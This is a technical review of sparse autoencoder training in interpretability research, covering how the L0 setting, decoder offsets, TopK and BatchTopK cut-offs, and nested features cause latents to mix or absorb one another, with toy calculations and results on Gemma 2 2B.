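In their five-feature experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used perpendicular features and BatchTopK. The true L0 was 2, and training at an L0 of 1.8 moved the autoencoder away from the correct solution. Feature 0 had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four features in one version and −0.4 in another. In both versions, latents 1 to 4 each took on a component of feature 0 with the same sign as the correlation.

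They then varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 and measured the mixing as the average cosine similarity between feature 0 and latents 1 to 4. The mixing grew as the correlation became stronger in either direction, and it always had the same sign as the correlation. There was no mixing at zero correlation. In another series they kept the correlation at 0.4 or −0.4 and varied the L0 between 1.7 and 2.0, and the mixing grew as the L0 fell. Below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features, and the analysis stopped there.

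Perpendicular features are the easy case, so the test was repeated with features that overlap slightly. The repeat used an L0 of 1.9 because 1.8 now damaged the latents too much to be informative. The results were noisier but had the same pattern of signs.

The 50-feature experiment used feature magnitudes averaging 1 (standard deviation 0.15) and a random correlation matrix. The most common feature fired on 34.5% of inputs and the rarest on 5%, with rates declining linearly in between. These rates add up to 9.9, but the paper gives the true L0 as 11, so the features must have fired somewhat more often than the stated rates.

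Training at an L0 of 11 recovered all 50 features, but training at 5 made every latent a mixture of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, some latents were also wrong, but many stayed correct. The features were perpendicular, so overlap between their directions caused none of the damage at 5. A sparsity penalty in ordinary regression can also lump correlated variables together, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that this takes very high correlation, and here small correlations were enough.

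The comparison at an L0 of 5 used 100,000 fresh samples. The autoencoder that had found the true features at an L0 of 11 had an error of 4.88 when its L0 was cut to 5. The autoencoder with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, which is 44% lower. With an L0 of 5, on average six of the eleven active features have no active latent. BatchTopK drops the weakest activations, whose squared magnitude averages about 0.8, so the expected error without mixing is about 6 × 0.8 = 4.8, close to the measured 4.88.

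They also plotted explained variance against L0 for a series of autoencoders, each trained at its own L0, and for the ground-truth autoencoder, with its directions fixed and only its L0 changing. Below an L0 of 11, the trained autoencoders explained more variance. At L0s of 1 and 2, they explained more than twice as much, although their latents hardly resembled the planted features.

The right L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. With 25 latents for the same 50 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected the autoencoder to represent the 25 most common features, which together have an L0 of 7.6. The latents were cleanest near that value and got worse when L0 was higher or lower. Even at 7.6, they contained parts of the features that had no latent, which is ordinary hedging.

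### Offsets, thresholds and the sign of the mixing

Theorem F.2 predicts positive mixing between any two features that occur together on inputs where one of them gets no active latent, whether or not the two are correlated. In these experiments, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix and anti-correlated features mixed negatively.

In the two-feature example, each feature is present on 60% of inputs. They occur together on 30%, compared with 36% if they were independent, so their correlation is −0.25. Yet the best latent 1 contains a large positive share of feature 2. According to a remark after the theorem, correlation sets the sign of the average of aᵢaⱼ, so for anti-correlated features the error falls in the direction of negative ε. The proof contradicts this. Both features are present on the relevant inputs and both magnitudes are positive, so correlation can change how often such inputs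 occur but not the sign of the slope.

The proof leaves out two parts of the trained autoencoders that matter for the sign. These are the decoder's learned offset and the batch-wide cut-off of BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues used to let the number of active latents vary from input to input.

Consider the offset. Call the amount of feature j that is missing from the reconstruction its leftover. Without an offset the leftover is aⱼ when feature j is present and its latent misses the cut, and zero otherwise. It is never negative, so adding a little of gⱼ to another latent can only help. An offset that contains an amount β of gⱼ changes this. When feature j is absent, the reconstruction now has too much of it, and the leftover is −β. When feature j is present and its latent doesn't fire, the leftover is aⱼ − β. When latent j fires, the leftover is still zero, because the encoder subtracts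 the offset before it reads the input. The best β makes the average leftover zero. The slope for tilting latent i towards feature j then becomes

−2 × covariance(value of latent i, leftover of feature j)

A negative component is now useful for anti-correlated features. When latent i fires, feature j is less likely than usual to be present, so the offset supplies too much of it, and the negative component subtracts the excess.

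The offset alone doesn't explain why independent features don't mix. When each input has a fixed number of slots, latents compete for them. Suppose there is one slot and two independent features, each with magnitude 1 and present half of the time, and latent 1 gets the slot when both are present. Feature 2 then loses its slot only on inputs where latent 1 fires, so the value of latent 1 and the unreconstructed part of feature 2 rise together. Even with the best offset, the slope is −0.17, so latent 1 should still tilt toward feature 2. In the example with 30% each, the offset changes the slope from −0.60 to −0.09, which is still negative.

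BatchTopK largely removes this competition. It ranks all the values in a batch of 1,024 inputs, so in effect it keeps every value above a nearly constant threshold, whatever else is active on the same input. Whether latent i fires then depends on feature i alone, and the leftover of feature j depends on feature j alone. If magnitudes are independent of each other, the slope works out as

−2 × v × h × C

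Here v is the average value of latent i when feature i is present, and h is the average leftover of feature j when j is present minus the average when it is absent. C is the covariance between the presence of features i and j. If the encoder sometimes drops feature j, h is positive, so the mixing has the same sign as the correlation and is zero when the features are independent. When the encoder drops nothing, as at an L0 of 2.0, h is zero. This matches the five-feature experiments.

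Autoencoders with a single latent, where latents can't compete to be active, give further evidence for the role of the offset. Chanin and colleagues trained them on two independent features, present on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent matched feature 1 cleanly, and the decoder offset contained feature 2 with a magnitude of 0.2, the feature's average across inputs. When feature 2 was present on 10% of the inputs with feature 1 and on 20% of those without, the latent took on a negative component of feature 2. When they reversed these rates, the component was positive under a weak sparsity penalty. It disappeared under a strong penalty, because a positive component makes the latent fire slightly more often. Repeating the five-feature experiment with the offset fixed at zero would test the explanation directly. If the offset is the explanation, anti-correlated features should then mix positively.

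Even the corrected slope doesn't account for how much the latents change. At an L0 of 1.8, only a tenth of the active features go without a latent, so h is small and the initial push is weak, but below 1.7 the latents were unrecognisable. The effect may reinforce itself, which the slope at the correct solution can't capture. Once latents 1 to 4 contain some of feature 0, feature 0's own latent matters less on many inputs, and leaving it off frees slots for other latents.

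Even with an offset, the correct dictionary can still have higher error than an incorrect one. In the example with 30% each, a decoder that always adds 0.43 of feature 2 reduces the correct dictionary's error from 0.30 to 0.17. But the error is lower still if the offset is all of g₂ and the two latents point along g₁ and g₁ − g₂. When only feature 2 is present, the offset alone reconstructs the input. When both features are present, the g₁ latent adds feature 1. When only feature 1 is present, the other latent replaces feature 2 with feature 1. The only error is 0.5 on the 10% of inputs with no features, which averages to 0.05 over all inputs.

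| Latent directions | Offset | Average error | Mean correlation coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| g₁ and g₂ | none | 0.30 | 1 |
| g₁ and g₂ | 0.43 g₂ | 0.17 | 1 |
| g₁ tilted by 32°, and g₂ | none | 0.115 | 0.93 |
| g₁ and g₁ − g₂ | g₂ | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Of the two wrong dictionaries, the one that reconstructs better recovers the planted features worse. These solutions were built by hand, so they don't show which one training would reach.

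The offset could also explain part of the gap between 4.88 and 2.73. The correct autoencoder needs no offset at an L0 of 11, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed only its L0 when they tested it at 5. A rough calculation from the firing rates and magnitudes suggests that refitting the offset would lower its error from 4.88 to about 4.1, still well above the trained autoencoder's 2.73. So about a third of the gap could come from the missing offset and the rest from the mixed latents.

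### Is the comparison fair to the plot?

Someone who ranks autoencoders by sparsity–fidelity plots could object that the ground-truth autoencoder lost because its L0 was set too low. Eleven features are active on average, and nobody who knew that would choose an L0 of 5. At an L0 of 11, the ground-truth autoencoder has almost no error, so no other dictionary can beat it.

The two-feature example supports this reply. If both latents can fire, the correct dictionary has zero error, while the tilted one has an error of 0.33 because its latents now count part of feature 2 twice. So each dictionary reconstructs better at the L0 that suits it. The plot from the 50-feature experiment also makes a somewhat uneven comparison, because its trained curve comes from many dictionaries, each fitted to its own L0, while its ground-truth curve comes from a single dictionary. A fairer comparison would also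 run the dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 with a limit of 11, where it would probably reconstruct worse than the ground-truth dictionary.

When a sparse autoencoder can use only five latents to describe an input, five mixed latents may describe it better than five pure ones. Mixing is fine for compression, but researchers train sparse autoencoders to find latents that each represent one feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed latents also harm steering, where researchers push a model's activation along one latent's direction to change its behaviour. If L0 is too low, the push could activate the dog, cat, bird and fish features at once, a combination that never occurs in training.

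The reply that the L0 was wrong only works if the true L0 is known, which requires synthetic data. With a language model, researchers pick an L0 and compare autoencoders there. If they pick one below the true value, a correct dictionary reconstructs worse than an incorrect one, and they can't tell from the plot that their L0 is too low. Cunningham and colleagues looked at such a curve in 2023 and saw no knee that might mark the right L0. This matters in practice because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for one layer of Gemma 2 2B is around 200, and most of the public autoencoders they surveyed are below 100.

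Looking at the whole curve instead of one point helps less than it seems. In the 50-feature experiment, the trained autoencoders' curve is above the ground truth's at every L0 below 11 and level with it at 11. Someone who plotted only L0 values up to 10 would conclude that the trained autoencoders are a Pareto improvement on the true features.

Even at a low L0, the plot correctly ranks a badly trained autoencoder last if it does worse on both scores. The ranking becomes misleading for dictionaries that reconstruct better than the ground truth does at the same L0, because they would have to reconstruct less accurately to recover the planted features. Without planted features, nobody can tell which autoencoders these are. A better ranking also wouldn't help with autoencoders trained at such a low L0, because mixed latents give a lower training loss, so every candidate would contain them.

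## More active latents than active features, and the same number on every input

When an autoencoder is allowed more active latents than there are active features, the ground-truth autoencoder still reconstructs perpendicular features with zero error and leaves the extra latents inactive. But many wrong dictionaries can also reach zero error, and then reconstruction error can't distinguish them from the planted one.

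### Two features that never occur together

Suppose two perpendicular features, g₁ and g₂, never occur on the same input. Each is present on half of the inputs, with magnitude 1, so the true L0 is 1. A TopK autoencoder with k = 2 could learn the planted directions or learn latents along g₁ and (g₂ − g₁)/√2. In the second case, when feature 1 is present, the first latent fires at 1 and the second is off. When feature 2 is present, the first fires at 1 and the second at √2, and their contributions add up to g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) = g₂. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but the second has a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.85, and its first latent fires on every input.

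This works only if the encoder has its own weights, because the first latent's encoder direction has to point along g₁ + g₂ while its decoder direction is g₁. A tied encoder would leave an error of 0.5 whenever feature 2 is present. Most sparse autoencoders have separate encoder weights, so this requirement doesn't rule out the problem for them.

The second latent can tilt away from g₁ by any angle θ below 90°, not just the 45° in this example, and the autoencoder still reconstructs feature 2 exactly if the second latent fires at 1/cos θ and the first at tan θ. As θ increases, MCC drops from 1 towards 0.5 but the error stays at zero, so training on reconstruction error doesn't push the latent back.

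Counting active latents separates the two dictionaries here. The planted one uses 1 per input and the wrong one uses 1.5, so a plot against measured L0 would favour the planted one, while a plot against k would put both at 2. Superposition can remove this difference. If g₁ and g₂ have a cosine of 0.2, the ground-truth latent for feature 2 has an activation of 0.2 when only feature 1 is present, and it fills the second slot. The ground-truth autoencoder then also uses two latents per input, and has an error of 0.04 that it wouldn't have at k = 1.

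### Training with too high an L0, then lowering it

When L0 is too low, wrong dictionaries can reconstruct better than the planted one, but when L0 is too high, they can only match it. This may explain why, in the 50-feature data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, every latent was wrong at an L0 of 5 while many stayed correct at 18. At 18 the planted dictionary has zero error, so the reconstruction loss does not push a latent away from its feature once it has found it. A comment under the forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes the wrong latents at a high L0 as degenerate solutions and links them to a similar problem in autoencoders with too many latents, which may learn duplicates.

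The same reasoning helps explain why lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, while raising it from 2 to 11 did not. In the example with two exclusive features, lowering k from 2 to 1 leaves only the second latent active when feature 2 is present, because that latent has the larger value. Once the encoder has adjusted, the error on those inputs is sin² θ, which falls steadily as the latent turns back towards g₂. Lowering L0 therefore replaces the tie with a gradient towards the planted direction.

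Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the latents learned at a low L0 are a local minimum, which training can't easily leave after L0 rises. Two features are too few to reproduce this. In the earlier example, where feature 1 alone, feature 2 alone and both together each occur on 30% of inputs, the tied autoencoder's error with both latents available is 1.2 sin² θ, where θ is the tilt of latent 1. This error falls steadily to zero as the tilt shrinks, so training would straighten the latent. With more features, perhaps several latents settle on blends of the same common features and leave a rarer one without a latent of its own, but the experiment doesn't establish this. Whatever the explanation, it is safer to start with L0 too high and lower it than to start too low and raise it.

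### Why JumpReLU can settle near the true L0

The training loss for JumpReLU autoencoders penalizes active latents, and this penalty can break the tie. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained these autoencoders on the 50-feature data with a range of penalty weights λ and found that L0 "sticks" near 11 over a wide part of the range.

Suppose the loss is the squared error plus a penalty of λ for each active latent. By a rough calculation, any λ between 0 and about 0.3 then makes the true L0 the best choice for the planted dictionary. Switching off a latent whose feature is present at magnitude a removes λ from the penalty but adds a² to the squared error, so it lowers the loss only if a² is less than λ. The magnitudes in this data average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so almost all are above 0.55, whose square is about 0.3. Almost every active feature therefore keeps its latent when λ is below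 about 0.3. Switching off a latent that contributes nothing to the reconstruction lowers the loss for any positive λ.

The details of the penalty matter too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso followed a recipe from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. According to the forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, the recipe came without code, benchmarks or a theoretical justification, and few people took it up. It replaces the count of active latents with a sum of terms

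tanh(c × value of the latent × length of its decoder direction)

where c is a constant. Each term rises from 0 and levels off near 1. A plain count charges the same for a weak firing as for a strong one, so in the example with exclusive features it would charge the first latent in full for its false firings at any tilt above zero. The tanh penalty falls as those firings get weaker, which pushes the tilt back towards zero.

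Whether L0 settles also depends on a gap between zero and the usual feature magnitudes. If magnitudes ran continuously down to zero, the SAE would cut off features weaker than about √λ, so L0 would change with λ. Magnitudes in language models may well be continuous like this, so a stable L0 in this data isn't much evidence that JumpReLU finds the right L0 there.

### When the number of active features varies

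TopK gives every input the same number of latents. The true L0 is an average over inputs, so even when k equals it, k can be too high for some inputs and too low for others. For example, if five perpendicular features are each present on 40% of inputs, independently and with magnitude 1, the true L0 is 2, but only about a third of the inputs have exactly two active features.

| Active features | Share of inputs | TopK with k = 2 |
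|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 2 spare latents |
| 1 | 26% | 1 spare latent |
| 2 | 35% | exact fit |
| 3 | 23% | 1 latent short |
| 4 | 8% | 2 latents short |
| 5 | 1% | 3 latents short |

On average, 0.41 active features per input get no latent, which is 21% of all active features. The spare latents on other inputs don't help. BatchTopK at an L0 of 1.8 leaves out only 10% of the active features, and that was enough to mix the latents when the features were correlated.

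The low-L0 theorem covers this case, because it only requires that some inputs have more than k active features. With these numbers, the rough formula for the best tilt gives each latent a tilt of about 7° towards each of the other four features. A decoder offset would reduce the tilt. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but expect their BatchTopK results to hold for TopK too because the two methods are so similar. That seems reasonable when L0 is wrong for both, but at the true L0, BatchTopK can fit these data almost perfectly and TopK can't.

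BatchTopK can use one latent on an input with one active feature and three on an input with three. A batch of 1,024 inputs from this example has about 2,048 active features in total, give or take 35, so BatchTopK drops less than 1% of active features on average. With the planted dictionary and no offset, TopK with k = 2 has an explained variance of 0.65 and BatchTopK has about 0.99, although both use the same directions and have an MCC of 1.

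On both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had a lower error than TopK at an L0 of 32. The inputs with the fewest active latents were mostly the marker that opens a text, which carries little information. Part of BatchTopK's advantage on a sparsity–fidelity plot may therefore come from distributing active latents better across inputs at the same L0, rather than from a better dictionary.

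*Priors in Time* (2025) treats the sparsity limit mathematically as a penalty on each active latent. TopK has a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch.

The shortage is relatively smaller when many independent features are active. In the synthetic data of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), an average of 60 features are active, with a standard deviation of at most 7.7. TopK with k = 60 would leave out about 3 of them per input, or 5%. The paper tried k = 60, 90 and 120 for both TopK and BatchTopK and reported the best setting. At k = 90, hardly any input has too few active latents, but the average input has 30 more active latents than active features. TopK can also recover more features than BatchTopK despite the shortage. In one setting of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), TopK recovered nearly all of the features while BatchTopK recovered almost none.

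BatchTopK is limited by applying one cut-off to all latents. Suppose feature 1 has magnitude 3 and a cosine of 0.2 with feature 2, so the latent for feature 2 reads 0.6 when feature 1 is present alone. If feature 3 has magnitude 0.5, any cut-off low enough to keep feature 3 also keeps that false reading. JumpReLU can give latent 2 a threshold of 1 and latent 3 a threshold of 0.3. BatchTopK has to use encoder offsets to lower the false reading, and the encoder weights then have to grow to make up for what the offsets subtract from the true readings.

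Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the single cut-off in a BatchTopK autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 750, made L0 too high for some latents and too low for others. They also found that encoder offsets varied much more between latents in BatchTopK than in JumpReLU, and that JumpReLU's thresholds spread out as L0 rose. Both findings fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

### TopK when every input has the same number of active features

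Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested TopK on data that suits it because every input has the same number of active features. They drew 16 random feature directions in 8 dimensions, made each of 50,000 inputs from three of them chosen at random, and trained autoencoders with 16 latents. TopK with k = 3 reached an MCC of 0.97 against the planted features, while an L1 autoencoder reached 0.63. Each input's code was also unique, because random directions in 8 dimensions guarantee this for up to four active features.

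The gap may overstate the benefit of fixing k. The features' values came from a normal distribution, so about half were negative. The L1 autoencoder uses ReLU, so its latents can't express negative values. The encoder in Song and colleagues' proof for TopK keeps each value's sign. If the TopK encoder in the experiment did too, the L1 autoencoder had a harder task.

In another test, TopK had 160 latents for 80 features, with k = 8. Its MCC with the planted features was still 0.95, but the MCC between two training runs was only 0.77. The first score covers only the 80 best pairs, so the other 80 latents can't lower it. In a similar test with 40 features and 160 latents, many more than 40 latents lay close to a planted feature, which suggests that some were near-duplicates. With 80 latents for 800 features, the MCC with the planted features fell to 0.75 and the MCC between runs to 0.60.

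To test the effect of setting k wrong, Song and colleagues used 40 features in 8 dimensions, with eight active on every input, and 40 latents. They trained five autoencoders at each even value of k from 2 to 16. MCC peaked at k = 8, fell sharply below it and declined slowly above it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same asymmetry with BatchTopK, perpendicular features and a varying number of active features, so the asymmetry doesn't seem to depend on one setup. When in doubt, Song and colleagues recommend setting k to about 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of active features.

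The location of the peak is weaker evidence than it looks, because eight is also the number of dimensions. If latents can take negative values, any eight latents with linearly independent directions can reconstruct every input exactly, whichever features the experimenter planted. So the experiment can't separate the effect of matching the number of active features from that of reaching the number of dimensions. MCC is also high by chance here, because a random direction in 8 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.75 with the nearest of 40 random features, although one-to-one matching lowers the score somewhat. Repeating the sweep in 100 dimensions would remove both problems.

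Song and colleagues note that TopK's reconstruction error keeps falling as k grows, so fidelity alone isn't enough to identify the best k. In their sweep, k = 16 reconstructs better than k = 8 but recovers the features worse. A sparsity–fidelity plot wouldn't show which of the two autoencoders is better, because they have different L0s.

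## Absorption: when one feature fires only if another does

If one feature occurs only when another is present, a wrong dictionary can reconstruct every input exactly with fewer active latents than the planted dictionary uses. Setting L0 to its true value is therefore not enough to recover the planted features.

If a language model has one direction for "starts with S" and another for "short", its activation on the word "short" contains both, and the planted code uses two latents. An autoencoder can use just one if its "short" latent points along the sum of the two directions and its "starts with S" latent stays off for that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In their terms, the general feature is the parent and the specific one is the child. In absorption, the child's latent contains the parent's direction, and the parent's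 latent, which otherwise tracks the parent, fails to fire when the child is present.

Feature splitting looks similar to absorption but does less harm. A large autoencoder may replace a "starts with L" latent with one for capital L and one for lowercase l. Each still concerns only the first letter, and together they cover every input that starts with L. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the difference using sets of inputs. In splitting, the narrow latents' inputs add up to those of the general latent and hardly overlap. In absorption, the parent's latent doesn't fire on some of the child's inputs.

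Mixing at a low L0 can affect any features that sometimes occur together. Absorption occurs only between nested features, but it can happen even when every active feature could have its own latent.

### A nested pair with unit magnitudes

Suppose two perpendicular features have magnitude 1. The parent, g₁, is present on 40% of inputs. The child, g₂, is present on half of those and never without the parent. So 20% of inputs are g₁, another 20% are g₁ + g₂, and the rest are zero. The true L0 is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

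The absorbing dictionary has latents along g₁ and (g₁ + g₂)/√2. Latent 1 has encoder direction g₁ − g₂, so its activation is 1 when the parent is alone and 0 when the child is also present. Latent 2 has encoder direction √2 × g₂, so it fires at 1.41 when both are present and contributes exactly g₁ + g₂. The dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly with at most one active latent, so its L0 is 0.4.

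Without a decoder offset, the squared errors at different L0 limits are:

| L0 limit | Planted dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

At an L0 of 0.4, the planted dictionary explains half of the variance and the absorbing dictionary explains all of it, but the absorbing dictionary recovers the planted features less well. Its latent 2 has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the child feature, which lowers the mean correlation coefficient to 0.85. Latent 1 points in exactly the parent's direction but fires on only half of the parent's appearances, so its recall is 0.5. Its precision is 1, so someone who looked only at the inputs where it fires would not notice a problem.

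At the true L0, the absorbing dictionary reconstructs as well as the planted one, whereas the tilted latents of the low-L0 examples do worse. Any pressure towards sparsity then favours it. A penalty on the number of active latents is 0.4λ for the absorbing dictionary and 0.6λ for the planted one. With an L1 penalty and decoder directions of length one, the values are 0.48λ and 0.6λ. TopK and BatchTopK have no penalty, but they limit the number of active latents. If the data contains other features that this limit doesn't fully cover, the slots that absorption frees can go to them.

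Chanin and colleagues prove that the L1 penalty on an input with both features keeps falling as absorption goes from none to complete. They let the absorbing latent's decoder vector grow longer, so the penalty falls from 2 to 1. If decoder vectors are held at length one, the penalty still falls throughout, but only to 1.41.

### When the two magnitudes vary

A single latent can only add the two features in a fixed ratio. If their magnitudes vary independently, the ratio in a given input will usually be different. Suppose both magnitudes have mean 1 and standard deviation σ. The best single latent for inputs where both features fire points along g₁ + g₂, but it leaves an average squared error of σ².

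With σ = 0.15, the absorbing dictionary's error over all inputs is 0.0045 at an L0 of 0.4. At that L0, BatchTopK would drop the weakest third of the planted dictionary's activations, for an error of about 0.14, so the absorbing dictionary still reconstructs much better. At an L0 of 0.6, the planted dictionary has zero error but the absorbing one still has some, because latent 1 can add more of the parent when the parent is stronger than the child, but no latent can subtract when the parent is weaker.

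Variation therefore helps the planted dictionary, but often not enough to prevent absorption. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the loss on a joint input is 2λ if two latents code it and λ + σ² if one does, so complete absorption has the lower loss whenever λ is above σ², which is 0.0225 here. By the earlier rough calculation, any λ up to about 0.3 keeps the L0 of the planted dictionary at its true value in data with this spread. Over most of that range, a JumpReLU autoencoder would have a lower loss if it absorbed a nested pair.

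Partial absorption also lowers an L1 penalty. Suppose latent 2 carries m units of the parent's direction for every unit of the child's, and latent 1 supplies the rest of the parent. The reconstruction is exact as long as the parent's magnitude is at least m times the child's, and for a child of magnitude 1 the penalty falls by 1 + m − √(1 + m²). A penalty on the number of active latents doesn't fall, because both latents still fire.

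### Absorption in toy data

Chanin tested these effects in a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. The data had four perpendicular features of magnitude 1 in 50 dimensions, and the autoencoder had four latents and an L1 penalty. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly.

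Chanin then let feature 1 occur only with feature 0, at the same 5% rate. Latent 0 fired at 0.99 when feature 0 was alone and not at all when feature 1 was also present. Another latent fired at 1.42 when both were present, almost exactly the √2 of the worked example. The two independent features were unaffected. Because feature 1 was present in only a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0, latent 0 still had a recall of 0.8 for feature 0.

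Absorption was partial when the magnitude of feature 0 varied. In the version of this test in *A is for Absorption*, the child's latent supplied about 0.78 units of feature 0 on joint inputs, and the parent's latent supplied any remainder. The parent's latent fired at 0.22 when the feature's magnitude was 1, at 0.12 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. So whether the parent's latent fires can depend on small differences in feature 0's magnitude.

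Absorption can happen even when the child sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, this was true of 5% of the child's appearances. With a weak L1 penalty, the parent's latent fired at 0.61 on joint inputs instead of 1. With a penalty four times as strong, it stopped firing on them, and the child's latent reconstructed both features. When the child was alone, that latent fired at 0.70, which reconstructs half a unit of each feature and leaves a squared error of 0.5. This error is large, but it occurs only on the rare child-only inputs, while the common joint inputs need one fewer active latent.

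Chanin and colleagues also found absorption with BatchTopK. Their data had 12 features, with a parent present on 40% of inputs, a child on 60% of those, and ten independent features on 15% each. They set the autoencoder's L0 to 2, slightly below the data's true L0 of 2.14. With absorption, an L0 of 1.90 is enough. Repeating the experiment at an L0 of 2.14 or higher would show whether absorption also happens when L0 is not too low.

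### First letters in a real language model

Because a word's first letter is always known, *A is for Absorption* uses it to measure precision and recall in a real model, Gemma 2 2B. The prompts give a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then a new word whose first letter the model must supply. Gemma 2 2B does this well, so its activations must contain information about the first letter.

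For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to recognise words that start with that letter. They then looked for the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. They searched the autoencoders with 16,000 and 65,000 latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. They also trained L1 autoencoders on the first eight layers of Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and TopK autoencoders on Llama.

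None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders had first-letter latents as good as the probes. Autoencoders with a low L0 tended to have precise latents that missed many words, while those with a high L0 tended to have less precise latents that missed fewer. The L0 that gave the best F1 also varied by letter.

In one layer 3 autoencoder with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", fired instead. Its cosine with the "starts with S" probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off latent 1085 damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent, but it had little effect once the probe's direction had been removed from latent 1085.

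To measure absorption, "A is for Absorption" looks at words whose first letter a probe classified correctly but on which no first-letter latent fired. Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and was at least slightly aligned with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. The rate was higher in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0, and every autoencoder tested showed some absorption.

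The test is deliberately strict and ignores words that several latents absorb together, as well as words on which the main latent still fires weakly. It therefore probably underestimates absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later position in the prompt. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a later version of the test that measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction, instead of switching latents off.

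Using that kind of test, Bussmann and colleagues measured an absorption rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents at an L0 of 40. By that measure, nearly half of the first-letter information was missing from the latents that should have carried it. Although the labels are certain, the probe only estimates the direction the model uses. The rate may also differ for other kinds of concept, because spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy in which every word has exactly one first letter.

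### How Matryoshka training removes the incentive

In a Matryoshka autoencoder, the early latents must also reconstruct the input without the later ones, so if an early latent doesn't fire because a later latent represents its feature instead, the early reconstruction gets worse.

Suppose the child in the nested pair is rarer and appears in a fifth of the inputs that contain the parent. The parent then appears alone in 32% of inputs and with the child in 8%. The autoencoder has two latents, and its training loss adds the reconstruction error from using only the first latent to the error from using both.

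| Dictionary | L0 | Error, first latent alone | Error, both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, with g₁ first | 0.48 | 0.080 | 0 | 0.080 |
| Absorbing, with g₁ first | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Absorbing, with g₁ + g₂ first | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.320 |
| First latent tilted 7° from g₁ towards g₂ | 0.48 | 0.065 | 0.005 | 0.070 |

Absorption now at least doubles the loss. With a penalty of λ per active latent, it would lower the total loss only if λ were above 1, whereas in ordinary training it does so at any λ above zero.

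The last row shows that Matryoshka training still leaves some hedging. A first latent that works alone does better if it tilts slightly towards the child. The damage is small at 7°. In the original example, where the child is present half of the time, the planted dictionary and the absorbing dictionary that puts g₁ + g₂ first both have a sum of 0.20, while a first latent tilted by 32° has a sum of at most 0.15. Matryoshka training therefore works best when the parent mostly occurs without any particular child, as a first letter does.

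Bussmann and colleagues compared a standard autoencoder with a Matryoshka autoencoder on their small feature tree, using as many latents as features and a true L0 of 1.23. In the standard autoencoder, the parents' latents did not fire when one of their children was active, and the latents of parents and children pointed in similar directions. In the Matryoshka autoencoder, the parents' latents kept firing, and each latent matched one planted feature with only small traces of others, as hedging would produce. The comparison slightly favoured the Matryoshka version because its training included a control that steered L0 towards the true value, described as an addition to the standard recipe. The control can't explain the whole difference, since an L1 penalty encourages absorption even at the true L0.

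For a small model trained on children's stories, a 300-latent autoencoder had a latent for female words that fired on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent autoencoder, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that still fired on "Lily".

### Other remedies

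Absorption here requires the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions to differ, because latent 1 encodes along g₁ − g₂ but decodes along g₁. Chanin's first remedy was to tie the two directions. In toy data this recovered the features, even when ten of them shared nine dimensions, though that superposition raised the reconstruction error above zero. Tying doesn't prevent absorption when only one latent can fire. In the nested pair with k = 1, a tied latent along g₁ + g₂ has an activation of 1.41 on inputs containing both features, compared with 1 for the parent's latent, so it is selected and the autoencoder absorbs perfectly. A follow-up post, *Broken Latents*, reports that tied autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B still showed absorption or something like it, and that tying failed in toy data with fewer latents than features.

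*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) penalises latents that point in similar directions. For each latent, the loss includes its squared cosine with the most similar other latent in a random block of 8,192. In the nested pair, the absorbing latents have a cosine of 0.71 and the planted ones 0, so the penalty favours the planted dictionary. It would also push apart latents whose features really do overlap, because a penalty on directions can't distinguish overlap from absorption.

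Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also take firing into account. For each latent and its nearest neighbour, they take the square root of the summed squared activations over a batch, add the two results, and multiply by the squared cosine between the latents. They argue that the sum is lower when one latent handles a concept consistently than when two share it, but whether this holds depends on the frequencies. In the nested pair with the child present half of the time, the sum is the same for both dictionaries, so only the cosine distinguishes them. With the rarer child of the Matryoshka example, the sum is lower for the planted dictionary. The condition for their argument held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

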